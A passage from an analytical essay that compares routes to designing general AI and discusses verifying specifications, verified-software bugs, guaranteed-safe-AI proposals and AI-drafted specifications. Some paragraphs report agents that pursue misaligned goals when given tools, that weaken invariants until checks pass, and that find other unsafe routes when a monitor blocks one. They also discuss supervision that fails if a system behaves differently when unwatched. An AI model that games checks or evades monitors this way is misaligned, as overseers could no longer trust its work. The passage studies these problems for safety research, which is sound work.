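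Spizzirri also argues that the known remedies undermine one another. More data about people's choices would help with the first problem, but if values conflict, the data will contain those conflicts. Keeping several objectives would help with the second, but their meaning may change. These are real difficulties for particular methods, but Spizzirri acknowledges that they do not rule out a fixed specification that nobody has thought of yet.

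Spizzirri cites a 2025 study by Lynch and colleagues as evidence that the danger is real. In the study, AI models with access to tools pursued misaligned objectives more often than ordinary evaluations suggested. The finding is consistent with Spizzirri's argument, but it doesn't show that fixed values are the cause, because poor training or a badly chosen objective could have the same effect.

Spizzirri proposes a system that, through continuing contact with people, keeps revising both its objectives and the concepts it uses to understand them. Whether anyone can build one is an open question. The system would still face the second problem, because it would have to act when values conflict. It could also be manipulated, or its values could drift in a harmful direction, so its developers would need a standard for telling improvement from drift. Spizzirri accepts that a fixed monitoring standard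 could bring back the problem the system was meant to avoid.

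## Comparing design routes by what they leave to guesswork

A designer who has settled on a goal, as a formula or as a process, still has to turn it into a working program. She could derive the program from theory, build it by hand from parts that theory suggests, copy a human brain, or set up an automated search for it. Depending on the route, she may settle an open choice with a theorem, an experiment, a search, an existing brain or a document describing the behaviour people want.

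### Deriving a program from AIXI

No program can compute AIXI, so Hutter also designed a version that could run in principle, called AIXItl. The designer sets a maximum program length of l bits and a maximum of t computing steps per cycle. The agent then works roughly like this:

1. It goes through every possible proof up to a fixed length and keeps the programs that provably never overestimate their own future reward, as AIXI's prior would calculate it.
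2. It throws out any program longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle it runs all the remaining programs for up to t steps. Each one proposes an action and claims an amount of future reward.
4. It takes the action that comes with the highest claim.

The proofs prevent a program from being selected because it overestimates its expected reward. Hutter showed that no program within the limits on length and computation time can consistently justify a higher estimate than AIXItl does.

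The computing time per cycle is of the order of t × 2^l. If l, the limit on program length, is 100 bits, each program can be only about as long as a dozen characters of text, but there are about 10^30 possible programs. Running each for a millionth of a second, one after another, would take about 40 million billion years per cycle. The search for proofs, which happens once at the start, would normally take far longer. Hutter thought a direct implementation was possible, at best, for toy environments.

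Even a designer with that much time would have to choose values for t and l, a maximum proof length and a set of logical axioms, in addition to the universal machine and horizon that AIXI requires. The guarantee also covers only rewards that a program can prove it will earn. If program A would earn 80 points but can prove only 10, and program B would earn 30 and can prove 20, AIXItl follows B. Hutter acknowledged this problem. He also acknowledged that, because AIXItl chooses a new program in every cycle, the new program may have to continue a plan it would never have started, like a chess player who takes over someone else's game.

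#### Monte Carlo AIXI

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes an agent that runs on an ordinary workstation because it gives up most of AIXI's generality. The agent considers only models that predict the next bit of a percept from a limited number of recent bits, rather than every computable environment, and it gives more weight to the simpler models. It also simulates a sample of possible futures rather than searching all of them, devotes more of the sample to actions that look promising, and averages the results.

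Simulating a sample of possible futures takes far less computation than searching all of them. In the version of the arcade game Pacman that the agent played, an action takes 2 bits and a percept takes 24, so a full search four cycles ahead could involve up to 2^104 futures, or about 2 × 10^31. The agent simulated 500 per move while it was learning.

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small games, and it played nearly as well as possible on all of them. The table lists the resources it needed for four of them.

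| Game | Cycles of experience | Simulated futures per move | Time per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A maze with four cells | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 seconds |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 seconds |
| Tic-tac-toe against a random opponent | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 seconds |
| Kuhn poker, played with three cards | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 seconds |

In Tiger, the agent gains 10 points for opening the door that hides a pot of gold and loses 100 for opening the one that hides a tiger. Listening deducts 1 point and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. Opening a door after listening once has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. If the agent listens twice and hears the same thing, the probability of being right rises to about 97% and the expected value to about 6.7. The agent has to learn the rules from experience and work out that listening again is worth the point.

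Pacman was much harder because it has about 10^60 possible states and the agent received only a few bits of information about nearby walls, food and ghosts. The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run away from ghosts. It hadn't learned to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long, empty corridors.

These are good results for a program that started with no knowledge of the games. But one of AIXI's attractions was that nobody had to retune it for each task, whereas Veness and colleagues used different settings for different games. They chose how many recent bits the agent could use (from 32 to 96), how far ahead it planned (from 2 to 12 cycles) and how often it acted at random.

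Some of these choices matter a great deal. In a harder version of Tiger, the agent can listen usefully only while sitting down and must stand up before opening a door. It averaged 3.97 points per cycle with the full planner and −0.97 with a simpler planner that used the same model and number of simulations. The two planners did about equally well on most of the other games, so a designer who tested only those might have concluded that the choice of planner didn't matter.

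Veness and colleagues proved that an ideal planner using this kind of mixture approaches the best long-run average reward if the environment has fixed rules, depends only on a limited stretch of recent history and always lets the agent recover from its mistakes. The last condition excludes the traps that make exploration dangerous. They admit that the argument connecting the theorem to their program is not completely rigorous. They added random actions because calculating how much exploration was worthwhile would have taken too much computation. They also say it would be unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound.

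### Building an architecture by hand

A cognitive architecture is a plan for how separate modules for memory, reasoning, learning and attention work together. One of the most ambitious is CogPrime, which Ben Goertzel and colleagues designed for the OpenCog software and described in a 900-page work in 2014. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021) reviews the theory behind this line of work.

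CogPrime's modules include logical inference, a search for useful programs, clustering and a system for directing attention. All work on one shared network of knowledge. Goertzel wants them to exchange unfinished results so that each can help the others when they get stuck, and he calls this cognitive synergy. For example, a reasoning module with too many possible steps to try might learn from another module which kinds of step have worked before.

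Goertzel uses theory in several parts of this design, including formal measures of simplicity and pattern. He treats agents like AIXItl as ideals that the modules approximate in practice by sampling some possibilities and reasoning about which to try next. He also reports theorems on when the modules' searches can run in an efficient recursive form on the shared network.

None of this determines which modules a mind needs or how much computing time each should get. Goertzel bases those decisions on cognitive science and his experience building a series of systems since 1997. He acknowledges that nobody yet has a theory that could guide the design of a general AI as precisely as aerodynamics guides the design of aircraft. The designer also has to choose the system's goals. Goertzel suggests goals such as joy, growth and survival, and expects a system's ethics to mature if it has the right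 architecture and upbringing.

Soares objected that CogPrime's designers had no answer in principle to questions such as how an agent should learn about an environment that contains it. He thought they were adding heuristics and hoping the system would become intelligent. A defender of CogPrime replied that a lot of theory had gone into the architecture, and that the human mind, which evolution produced by adding one mechanism after another, doesn't have a general solution to those problems either.

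The reply seems right about capability, and Soares agreed that this approach could probably produce general intelligence. His main concern was what goals the resulting system would have. Evolution gave people a jumble of desires, and he expected a system built in a similar way to end up with a different jumble. The human brain shows that a mind can work without a tidy theory, but a designer may still be unable to choose what such a mind wants.

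### Copying a brain

A sufficiently accurate simulation of a person's brain would have that person's beliefs, values and way of deciding, without anyone having to write them down. Copying a brain therefore settles more of the specification at once than any other route. The designer can also test the copy by comparing it with the original person.

She doesn't know how much biological detail to copy. A map of which neurons connect to which might be enough, or she might also need the strength of every connection, the chemistry inside each cell and the rules for how all these change as the person learns. If she leaves out something important, the copy may fail completely, which would at least be obvious. It would be worse if the copy talked normally and remembered its childhood but gradually became less patient or less kind. She would need experiments to find out which details matter, and a short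 conversation with the copy wouldn't be enough.

Soares, writing for MIRI, doubted that anyone would finish a complete copy of a brain before someone else worked out the brain's algorithms and used them in ordinary software. That software might have human abilities without human motives, so the main advantage of copying would be lost.

Hutter raised the possibility that evolution may have stored information in our genes that guides human reasoning and that no short formula could replace. This would make copying look more important, and engineers could add the information to an AI by taking it from genes or brains. But Hutter recognised that it would then be impossible to derive an efficient general AI from a simple definition like his. He called this a serious problem, though he had no evidence that intelligence works this way.

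### Letting a search find the program

Evolutionary algorithms and neural-network training leave most of the design to an automated search. The designers choose a score, a source of data or experience, and the range of programs to search. For a neural network, that range is every possible setting of its weights. The finished system still has a prior and a decision rule in some form, but nobody wrote them, and they may be hard to find.

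Bird and Layzell's 2002 experiment, in which a search for an oscillator found a radio receiver, shows how this can go wrong. The evolved circuit didn't use the board's capacitors, which a human engineer would use in any ordinary oscillator. As MIRI points out, anyone who wanted a circuit that worked on other boards, with no computer nearby, would have been badly disappointed. The score measured whether the signal oscillated, but it left out a requirement that an engineer would have taken for granted, that the circuit produce the signal itself.

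More testing would help only if the tests included what the designers had overlooked. Bird and Layzell would have found the problem immediately by moving the circuit to an empty room, but the circuit would probably have passed a thousand tests on the same bench.

On this route, useful theory has come both before and after working systems. According to Goertzel, researchers took genetic algorithms from biology, got them working, and developed a useful theory much later. With deep neural networks, fairly useful theory came early, but results were unimpressive for decades until the supporting technology improved. Nobody in either case derived the details of a working system from a general theory of minds.

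### Written principles for language models

Developers of large language models use the search route but add a document in ordinary language, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. These informal specifications describe the behaviour the company wants, but their words don't have one fixed meaning, and a separate training process has to produce that behaviour.

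OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the core of the Spec is a chain of command for instructions that conflict. OpenAI's hard rules come first, and neither developers nor users can override them. Other rules are defaults. If a user asks for help making a bomb, the model should refuse no matter what else the user says. If a user asks the model to make fun of him, it should generally do so, even though by default it shouldn't be abusive. For grey areas, the Spec offers worked examples and lists of considerations. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without demanding an ethical justification.

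OpenAI calls the document "an interface, not an implementation" and says that people, not models, are its main audience. Benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal, but the company doesn't want its models to pursue it on their own initiative. They are supposed to follow the chain of command. OpenAI therefore doesn't have to define what is good for humanity, but a lot depends on who gives the instructions and where OpenAI draws the hard limits.

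The company considers whether a more intelligent model would need only a short instruction such as "be helpful and safe". It concludes that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where success has a clear standard, but doesn't determine how to trade values off against each other. The formal work on inferring values reached much the same conclusion.

OpenAI gives several reasons why its models don't fully behave as the document describes. Training may lag behind a revision or accidentally teach the wrong thing. It also can't cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for reasons that make it behave wrongly elsewhere. The document also keeps changing. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an update on 18 August that covered, among other things, teenagers' relationships with AI assistants and how a model should respond to false premises.

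#### Testing the documents for gaps

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for places where such documents fail to settle what a model should do. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, then had language models write requests in which the two values of a pair conflict. In one request, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing will definitely cut IT costs by 50%.

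Variants that pushed harder towards one value or the other brought the total to more than 410,000 scenarios. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to them, and another model scored each answer on both values, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). The measure of disagreement was the standard deviation of the twelve scores on whichever value divided the models more. The threshold for high disagreement was 1.5, which is the standard deviation if six models score 3 and six score 6. In a varied set of about 300,000 scenarios, more than 70,000 showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

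Models from different companies might disagree because their developers want different things, so it is more informative to compare five OpenAI models that were all trained to follow the same Model Spec. After removing near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues still found 26,295 scenarios that produced high disagreement among these five. The models also differ in size and training, so gaps in the Model Spec may not explain all of the disagreement.

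To check, Zhang and colleagues sampled 1,000 scenarios from each group and had three language models judge whether each answer complied with the Model Spec. They took the majority verdict. An answer failed if the judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Scenarios | All five answers pass | All five answers fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
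| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

The fall in the middle column is not very surprising, because five very different answers are more likely to include a bad one. The last column is more informative, because if the answers cover a wide range and none is acceptable, the document may contain incompatible requirements. When Zhang and colleagues read these cases, they found principles that contradicted each other or had more than one reasonable interpretation. But a flaw shared by all five models could also make them all fail, so the percentages alone don't prove a contradiction.

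The cases where all five answers pass are also a problem for the Model Spec, because some of these answers take completely different approaches and it doesn't indicate which is better. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that when principles conflict or leave gaps, the choice is left to the people who rate answers and to the training algorithm.

The judges also often disagreed, with any two giving the same verdict only about 70% of the time. Their overall agreement was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the scenarios with the most disagreement among OpenAI's models, all five answers failed in 9.7% of cases by majority verdict, but in 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough to fail an answer. Much of this difference came from judges reading the same sentences differently.

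The scenarios are deliberately difficult, so these figures don't measure how often the Model Spec fails in everyday use. But an AI that works on its own for long periods will meet conflicts that nobody planned for, and the study shows that even a long, careful document can leave many of them unresolved.

### The routes side by side

The table shows what settles the main parts of the design on each route.

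| Route | What settles the goal | What settles beliefs and decisions | What the designer still has to guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXItl | The people or device supplying rewards | A theorem, once someone has set the limits | The limits, the axioms, the horizon and the universal machine |
| Monte Carlo AIXI | The people or device supplying rewards | Theory for the method, experiment for the settings | Which environments to consider and how far to search |
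| CogPrime | The designers, then the system's education | Partly theory, mostly judgement and experiment | Which modules are necessary and how they should interact |
| Brain emulation | Copying | Copying | How much detail to copy, and whose brain |
| Evolution or training | A score that the designers choose | Automated search | What the score leaves out |
| Training with written principles | Written guidance, as raters and models interpret it | Automated search | How to resolve conflicts, and whether the training carries over to new situations |

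No theorem determines the goal on any of these routes. They differ mainly in what they leave to guesswork about beliefs and decisions, and just counting the guesses would be misleading. AIXItl's designer must choose several numbers, but she can list them and work out what each one does. Someone who trains a neural network makes fewer decisions about how it reasons, because the search determines the rest, and she may never find out what those other decisions were.

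### The dispute over "messy" AI

AI safety researchers have long disagreed about which kind of ignorance is more dangerous. Paul Christiano wanted to find ways to make "messy" systems safe, meaning systems produced by a search such as neural-network training. Several researchers at MIRI wanted to develop principled designs first. Jessica Taylor, then a MIRI researcher, described the intuitions on each side.

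One argument for MIRI's approach is that a confusing ability often turns out to have a simple algorithm behind it, as planning in chess did. Engineers who know the algorithm can explain why a system does what it does, while those who train a neural network to do the same thing may get good results but remain just as confused. For example, a network that predicts whether mathematical statements are true must deal with logical uncertainty somehow, but training it doesn't teach anyone how to do so.

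Christiano's side argues that because safety researchers are a small minority, they are unlikely to invent a better kind of AI than everyone else. They should therefore look for a way to make AI safe that applies to whichever kind works best. If no such method exists, there is probably a clear reason, and knowing that reason would be useful. Good reasoning may also be as untidy as biology, in which case learning will beat any set of rules that people write.

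Christiano also thought that people could supervise a learning system without checking everything it did. If an AI makes one decision per second and a person spends a full day examining one in every million, the work takes her about one day in twelve. Other AI systems can help her, so her supervision can improve as the AI does. But this works only if the system behaves the same way when she isn't checking and the harm from the other 999,999 decisions is tolerable.

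Taylor found both sets of intuitions at least somewhat persuasive. She thought the approaches could work together if theorists found good reasoning methods that were too slow to run and engineers trained practical systems to imitate them. She was fairly optimistic about Christiano's approach, but she noted that finding a method that makes any capable design safe might be much harder than finding one safe design. Wei Dai was more pessimistic than either side. He expected a safe AI to be more complex than an unsafe one, and so to take more resources to design, maintain and protect from attack.

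#### Dewey's estimate

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated how useful MIRI's theoretical programme would be. He agreed that AIXI, Solomonoff's predictor and causal decision theory were unsatisfactory, and that some design mistakes in a powerful AI could be catastrophic. Even so, he gave a mature version of the theory about a 20% chance of significantly helping to build safe AI if researchers did little other work on the problem, and about a 10% chance once he allowed for other work.

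Dewey's main reason was that he could find no case where a complete theoretical description of this kind had helped anyone predict, explain or fix the behaviour of a real AI system. A practical system would also have to approximate the theory, and the approximation might lose the properties that made the theory attractive. For example, Monte Carlo AIXI's guarantee covers a far narrower range of environments than AIXI was meant for. Few AI researchers outside MIRI were enthusiastic about the programme either, and Dewey didn't think MIRI's unusual writing style was the main cause.

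He thought it more promising to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He stressed that he was uncertain, and he had raised his estimate because thoughtful people at MIRI disagreed with him.

#### What trained systems have settled since

Large language models succeeded without anyone first solving the problems on MIRI's list, which makes Dewey's doubts look stronger. Much of his remaining hope for the theory came from the possibility that advanced AI wouldn't look much like the machine learning of 2017, but the leading systems are still trained neural networks.

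Calling a language model an approximation of Solomonoff's ideal predictor doesn't guarantee anything about its behaviour if, as Sterkenburg objects, any computable prediction method counts as an approximation on some universal machine. Some researchers still find it helpful to think of models that learn to predict text in this way, and one could argue on that basis that these systems do follow the theory.

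The theory may have helped in a less direct way. MIRI reports that DeepMind's founders regarded the completion of Shane Legg's thesis, which built on Hutter's work, as one of four signs that the time was right to start working on general AI. The theory had convinced them that the problem was understood well enough to begin practical work, though they didn't set out to implement AIXI.

Soares wanted a theory in order to have grounds for confidence in the system. If nobody can apply MIRI's theory to neural networks, that is a good reason to doubt its usefulness, but such grounds are still necessary.

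The alternative that Dewey preferred has not been shown to work in the way he wanted either. Developers now train models on human examples and approval, and the models often give excellent answers. But Dewey wanted confidence that a system was reasoning in ways people would accept, and good answers are only indirect evidence of that. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that even the standard for a good answer is often unclear. Dewey said that the evidence most likely to change his mind about the theory would be a complete formal description that helped someone understand or repair a real AI system.

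## Checking a specification and the system built from it

Whatever approach they take, designers have to check that the system meets its specification (verification) and that the specification matches what people need (validation). A mathematical proof can provide very strong verification but not validation, as even a one-line program can illustrate.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose a programmer needs a program that sorts numbers, so that it turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3. She writes a specification that only requires the output to be in order:

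out[i] ≤ out[i + 1], for every position i except the last

A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list is useless, but it provably meets this specification, because an empty list contains no neighbouring numbers that could be in the wrong order.

The specification lacks a condition that the output contain the same numbers as the input:

count(v, out) = count(v, in), for every number v

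Here count(v, L) is the number of times v appears in the list L. With this condition added, the proof fails. For the input 3, 1, 2, the number 3 appears once in the input and not at all in the output, so the condition would require 0 = 1. To meet the specification, the programmer now has to write a program that sorts.

She could have added a condition that was too weak. If she only required every number in the output to appear in the input, the empty list would still pass. If she required the two lists to contain the same values, but not the same number of each, a program could turn 2, 1, 2 into 1, 2. Even the correct pair of conditions doesn't limit how long the program takes. If she uses the program to sort customer records by surname, the conditions also don't determine which of two customers with the same surname comes first. The proof won't reveal these gaps, so someone has to think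 about what the list is for.

With a proof, the user therefore has to trust the specification instead of the program. This is usually an improvement, because two short conditions are easier to check by reading than a long program. But the user also has to trust everything the proof relies on, including the tool that checked it and the libraries, operating system and hardware that the program runs on. Engineers call these, together with the specification, the trusted computing base.

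### Bugs in verified software

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) tests how far this trust is justified for three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each prototype keeps copies of the same data on several servers, and the copies have to stay consistent even when messages arrive late or out of order. The developers had written machine-checked proofs that their protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate, keep the copies consistent. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months reading the code and testing it with faults such as duplicated messages and interrupted disk writes, and they found 16 bugs.

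| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | A check for a missing photo tested the wrong variable, so it always passed |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool accepted any program at all if the prover had crashed |
| Shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and disk | 11 | A server erased its old backup before it had saved the new one |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

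One of the specification bugs closely resembles the sorting example. Suppose a customer's computer sends "add £100 to this account", gets no reply and sends the request again. IronFleet's code recognised the duplicate and ignored it, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the protection off, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers disputed that this was a bug. They said they already knew about the gap, their definition of correctness didn't include this protection, and the application could remove duplicates itself. But if an application's programmer assumed that IronFleet would remove them, the application could still get wrong results from a verified system.

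This kind of sabotage is also a practical way to validate a specification. If a developer deliberately breaks the program and it still passes verification, the specification doesn't cover what she broke. She then has to decide whether the missing behaviour matters. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that makes such changes at random. On three IronFleet functions, it took an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts, respectively, to disable the duplicate protection without failing verification. MIT's lecture notes *Study of correctness of verified systems* point out that a specification may also promise too much.

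IronFleet's build tool had a bug that meant it could report success even for a program that asserted something false. The tool stopped reading the verifier's output at the line that gave the number of errors, so it missed a later line showing that the prover had died. The prover crashed because IronFleet's distribution contained a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries.

Another bug affected code that Verdi's developers had verified. When a server that had missed more than 500,000 requests tried to catch up, a function on the leading server called itself so many times that it ran out of memory and crashed. The logic was correct, but the proof didn't cover the function's memory use.

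The zero in the table is good evidence for verification, because these protocols are notoriously hard to implement and Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for protocol bugs. They found 12 protocol bugs in a sample of 555 bug reports from four widely used unverified systems. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. Still, verified components should have fewer bugs, because a component can violate a verified property only if the programmer makes a mistake and the specification or the verifier has a matching flaw that hides it.

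#### Compilers and the seL4 kernel

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) found a similar pattern in compilers, the programs that translate source code into processor instructions. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, they generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. If the results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. They reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested had silently produced incorrect code at some point.

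One of these was CompCert, a compiler whose developers had proved most of its translation correct. It had six bugs of this kind in its first stage, which the proof did not cover. One of them made it treat −1 as greater than 1. Two more bugs came from the specification. CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction, so the compiler could produce a number that didn't fit. The next tool in the chain caught the error.

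CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to more of the first stage. Yang and colleagues then tested the version under development in early 2011 for about six years of processor time, and it was the only compiler they tested that they never found generating incorrect code. However, Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) report that after the same generator had apparently stopped finding bugs in two other compilers, researchers using different methods found many more. A generator can stop finding bugs because it never produces the programs that would trigger them. Regehr, who worked on both studies, adds that confidence in CompCert depends on whether its formal descriptions of C and of the processor are right.

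The same dependence affects seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof. Its developers stated in 2009 that they assumed the compiler, the hand-written assembly code and the hardware were correct. Yang and colleagues point out that an incorrect compiler can undermine such a proof, because the proof is about the source code but the processor runs the compiler's output.

A larger proof can shorten this list of assumptions. If engineers prove a property of the final machine code, they no longer have to trust the definition of C they used along the way. A mistake in that definition would either block the proof or make no difference to the property. The engineers would still have to trust the top-level specification and a model of the hardware.

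### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending this approach to AI under the name "guaranteed safe AI". The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder, set up a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop the idea. The proposal has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings
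- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the safety specification in the world model, or that the probability of a violation is below some limit

For example, suppose an AI controls the gates of a dam. In the world model, rain raises the water by at most 2 centimetres an hour, and open gates lower it by 3. The safety specification requires the water to stay below 50 metres. The AI checks the level every hour and keeps the gates open whenever it is at 49 metres or above. The verifier can prove that this meets the specification if the water starts below 49 metres. After a check that finds the water below 49 metres, rain can add at most 2 centimetres before the next check. After any other check, the gates are open and the water falls, so the level never passes 49.02 metres.

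This proof has the same weaknesses as the proofs for IronFleet and CompCert. A storm could raise the water by 5 centimetres an hour, or a gate could jam. An AI could also meet the specification by leaving the gates open all year, because an empty reservoir satisfies it just as the empty list satisfied the earlier specification. The town below the dam would then have no drinking water.

#### What a general AI would need

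For a general AI that can write emails, hire people and run software, the world model would have to cover how people react, what other AIs do, and how the AI's actions affect its own hardware. The safety specification would have to define harm in the world model's terms, which raises again the problem of finding diamond in a learned model. The verifier would have to establish properties of a neural network with billions of parameters, or of everything the network produces.

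A defender of the proposal could reply that an inexact world model is enough if it allows for everything that might happen. The dam's engineers could assume up to 5 centimetres of rain an hour and build bigger gates. This is how engineers normally deal with uncertainty, and it works well for water. But almost any email could lead someone to do something terrible, so a model that allowed for every possible reaction might leave the verifier unable to approve any email. To get useful answers, the designers would need probabilities, which would have to come from a prior or from data.

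The guarantee is then only as good as the world model. Suppose the verifier proves that, if the model is right, the chance of a disaster is at most one in a million. If the engineers think there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters, they can only limit the overall chance of a disaster to about 1%, and a better proof would hardly lower that limit.

A defender of formal specification can reply that the specification only needs to exclude unacceptable effects, not describe everything people value. For example, it can forbid a release of nerve gas without defining what makes a life meaningful. But a short list of forbidden effects may permit bad outcomes that nobody listed, and adding items creates more possible conflicts between them. Ten requirements form 45 pairs, and someone may have to check each pair.

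If the AI supplies a proof that its plan or program is safe, a small, simple checker can examine the proof, and nobody has to analyse the whole neural network. Checking a proof is routine even though finding one may take great intelligence. This seems to be the most promising part of the proposal, because the same checker can be used however capable the AI becomes. The checker would still need a specification covering the AI's answers to questions and its other effects on people.

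Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) wrote the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* with more than 100 contributors from companies, universities and government institutes in 13 countries. They say that quantitative limits on the probability of dangerous behaviour could give assurances like those for jet engines and nuclear reactors, but they judge that current methods can't give strong assurances about the behaviour of the most advanced AI systems. They see narrower uses for proof, such as establishing particular properties of code that an AI has written or of the software that contains the AI.

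They also describe a system that would only check the actions another AI proposes, without acting on its own. It would estimate the probability that an action violates any plausible interpretation of the safety specification, and block the action if the risk was too high. The system would therefore depend less on one exact wording, but someone would still have to choose the acceptable risk and decide which interpretations are plausible.

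### Having AI write the specification

Formal specifications have been rare partly because they are slow to write. AI systems can now draft them quickly, which makes it more urgent to know whether the drafts match what people intended.

*Specula* (Cheng, Su et al., 2026) reports the most impressive results so far. Specula uses AI coding agents to write specifications for existing software in TLA+, a language that describes a system as a set of possible states and the steps between them. Each specification has a model of how the code behaves and a list of invariants, which are conditions that must hold in every state. In earlier projects, experts took months to write this kind of specification. A separate program then searches the states the model can reach for one that breaks an invariant.

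Specula found 249 bugs in 48 open-source systems, and Cheng and colleagues reproduced all of them in the real code. They reported 89 to the developers, who confirmed 68 and fixed 24.

A good specification has to reflect what the system's developers intended, which a textbook can't always supply. Databases like MongoDB store each entry on several servers, and under the textbook rules an entry is committed only once most of the servers have saved it to disk. MongoDB, however, can be set to treat an entry as committed once most of the servers hold it in memory, which is faster but less safe. Checking MongoDB against a specification copied from the textbook would have flagged this deliberate choice as a bug. Specula found the decision in the history of changes to MongoDB's code and wrote a weaker invariant that allowed it.

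Cheng and colleagues report that, without Specula's checks, coding agents invent paths through the code, oversimplify how processes interact, and fall back on specifications they saw in training. An agent that has to make a check pass may also weaken an invariant until nothing violates it, much as a specification for sorting is too weak if it requires a sorted list but not the right numbers. Specula therefore compares the agent's model with recordings of the real program. The model has to allow everything the program was seen to do. It also has to rule out invalid states, because a model that permits everything would match the recordings too.

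An imperfect specification can still be useful for finding bugs. If Specula reports a false violation, the attempt to reproduce it in the real code will fail, and someone can discard the report. If the specification omits an important requirement, the only consequence is that Specula misses some bugs. The same omission is more serious in a proof of safety, because it makes the proof easier and no failure reveals it.

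#### Specifications for AI agents

Results are weaker when the requirement starts as an ordinary sentence and there is no code to compare it with. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in agents based on large language models. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the models' translations from English into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

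Mistranslated formulas are often grammatical, so a computer accepts them. For example, a rule might say that an agent must check a user's identity before it opens her records. A formula that only requires both events to happen at some point would let the agent open the records first. A verifier could then prove that the agent's plan satisfies the formula even if the plan breaks the rule, and the proof would give people false confidence.

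An alternative is to monitor the agent as it works and block each unsafe action. In one study in the review, this reduced unsafe actions by about 65% for agents in a simulated household. But blocking individual actions may not be enough. In another study, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents that handled customers' transactions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one unsafe route, the agents found others. The monitor had rules only for single steps, while the relevant specification covers the whole task.

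None of these figures is settled. Dantas and colleagues gave seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest possible rating for certainty because each rests on one or two studies in a narrow area. One reviewer originally selected the studies, although three people later repeated the screening with good agreement.

*Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* (Rehan, Ghahremani and Adriano, 2026) describes a method meant to make the translation easier to check. A language model breaks a goal, such as responding correctly to a sudden obstacle on the road, into smaller conditions and writes each one as a logical rule with an explanation. It also assesses which conditions are necessary and which sets of them are sufficient. Separate software checks the rules for contradictions and for conflicts with fixed safety requirements.

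Rehan and colleagues tested this on two driving scenarios and report that it produced minimal sets of rules. A person can trace each rule back to the legal or safety principle behind it, which should make validation easier. But the language model judges necessity and sufficiency using the English sentences, while the software checks the logical versions, so both checks can pass even when the model mistranslates a sentence, provided the resulting rule contradicts nothing.

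### A claimed proof that nobody can specify harm

Some researchers think there is a more fundamental problem than bad translations. In *What is Harm?*, Young (2025) claims to prove that no specification can completely capture harm if something outside the specification determines what is harmful.

The argument uses information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. Let O be the true division of situations into harmful and harmless, and let S be the specification. H(O) is the uncertainty about whether a situation is harmful. If half of all situations are harmful, H(O) is 1 bit. I(O; S) is the amount by which the specification reduces that uncertainty. Young's theorem is

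I(O; S) < H(O)

so some uncertainty always remains. The proof is a sketch with two steps. Since O is external to the specification, it contains information that the specification lacks. A perfect specification would contain all of that information, which is a contradiction.

The first step fails because a specification can be external to what it describes and still contain all the information about it, as a photocopy contains every word of the original. If there are only eight possible actions and four are harmful, a specification can list the four, and I(O; S) then equals H(O). The theorem therefore holds only if we assume that a specification always omits some information about harm, which is what the theorem was supposed to prove. The assumption is plausible for real situations, and Young compares a specification to a map that can't contain everything about the territory.

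Young also argues from ambiguity. If a third of people take "harm" to mean physical injury, a third emotional distress and a third economic damage, the word has about 1.58 bits of uncertainty. Young's example is a hospital that can treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries. People disagree about which choice minimises harm, and better predictions of the medical outcomes wouldn't settle it. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants a single correct specification. But a designer can choose one of the meanings, or forbid all three kinds of harm. Her specification is then complete, though it depends on a contestable choice, as it would if she had to choose a universal machine or a way of adding up people's utilities.

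Even if the theorem were true, an incomplete specification could still prevent harm. Young proposes the ratio I(O; S)/H(O) as a measure of safety and says that a lower ratio means a more dangerous system. Suppose the eight actions are equally likely to come up, and compare two specifications:

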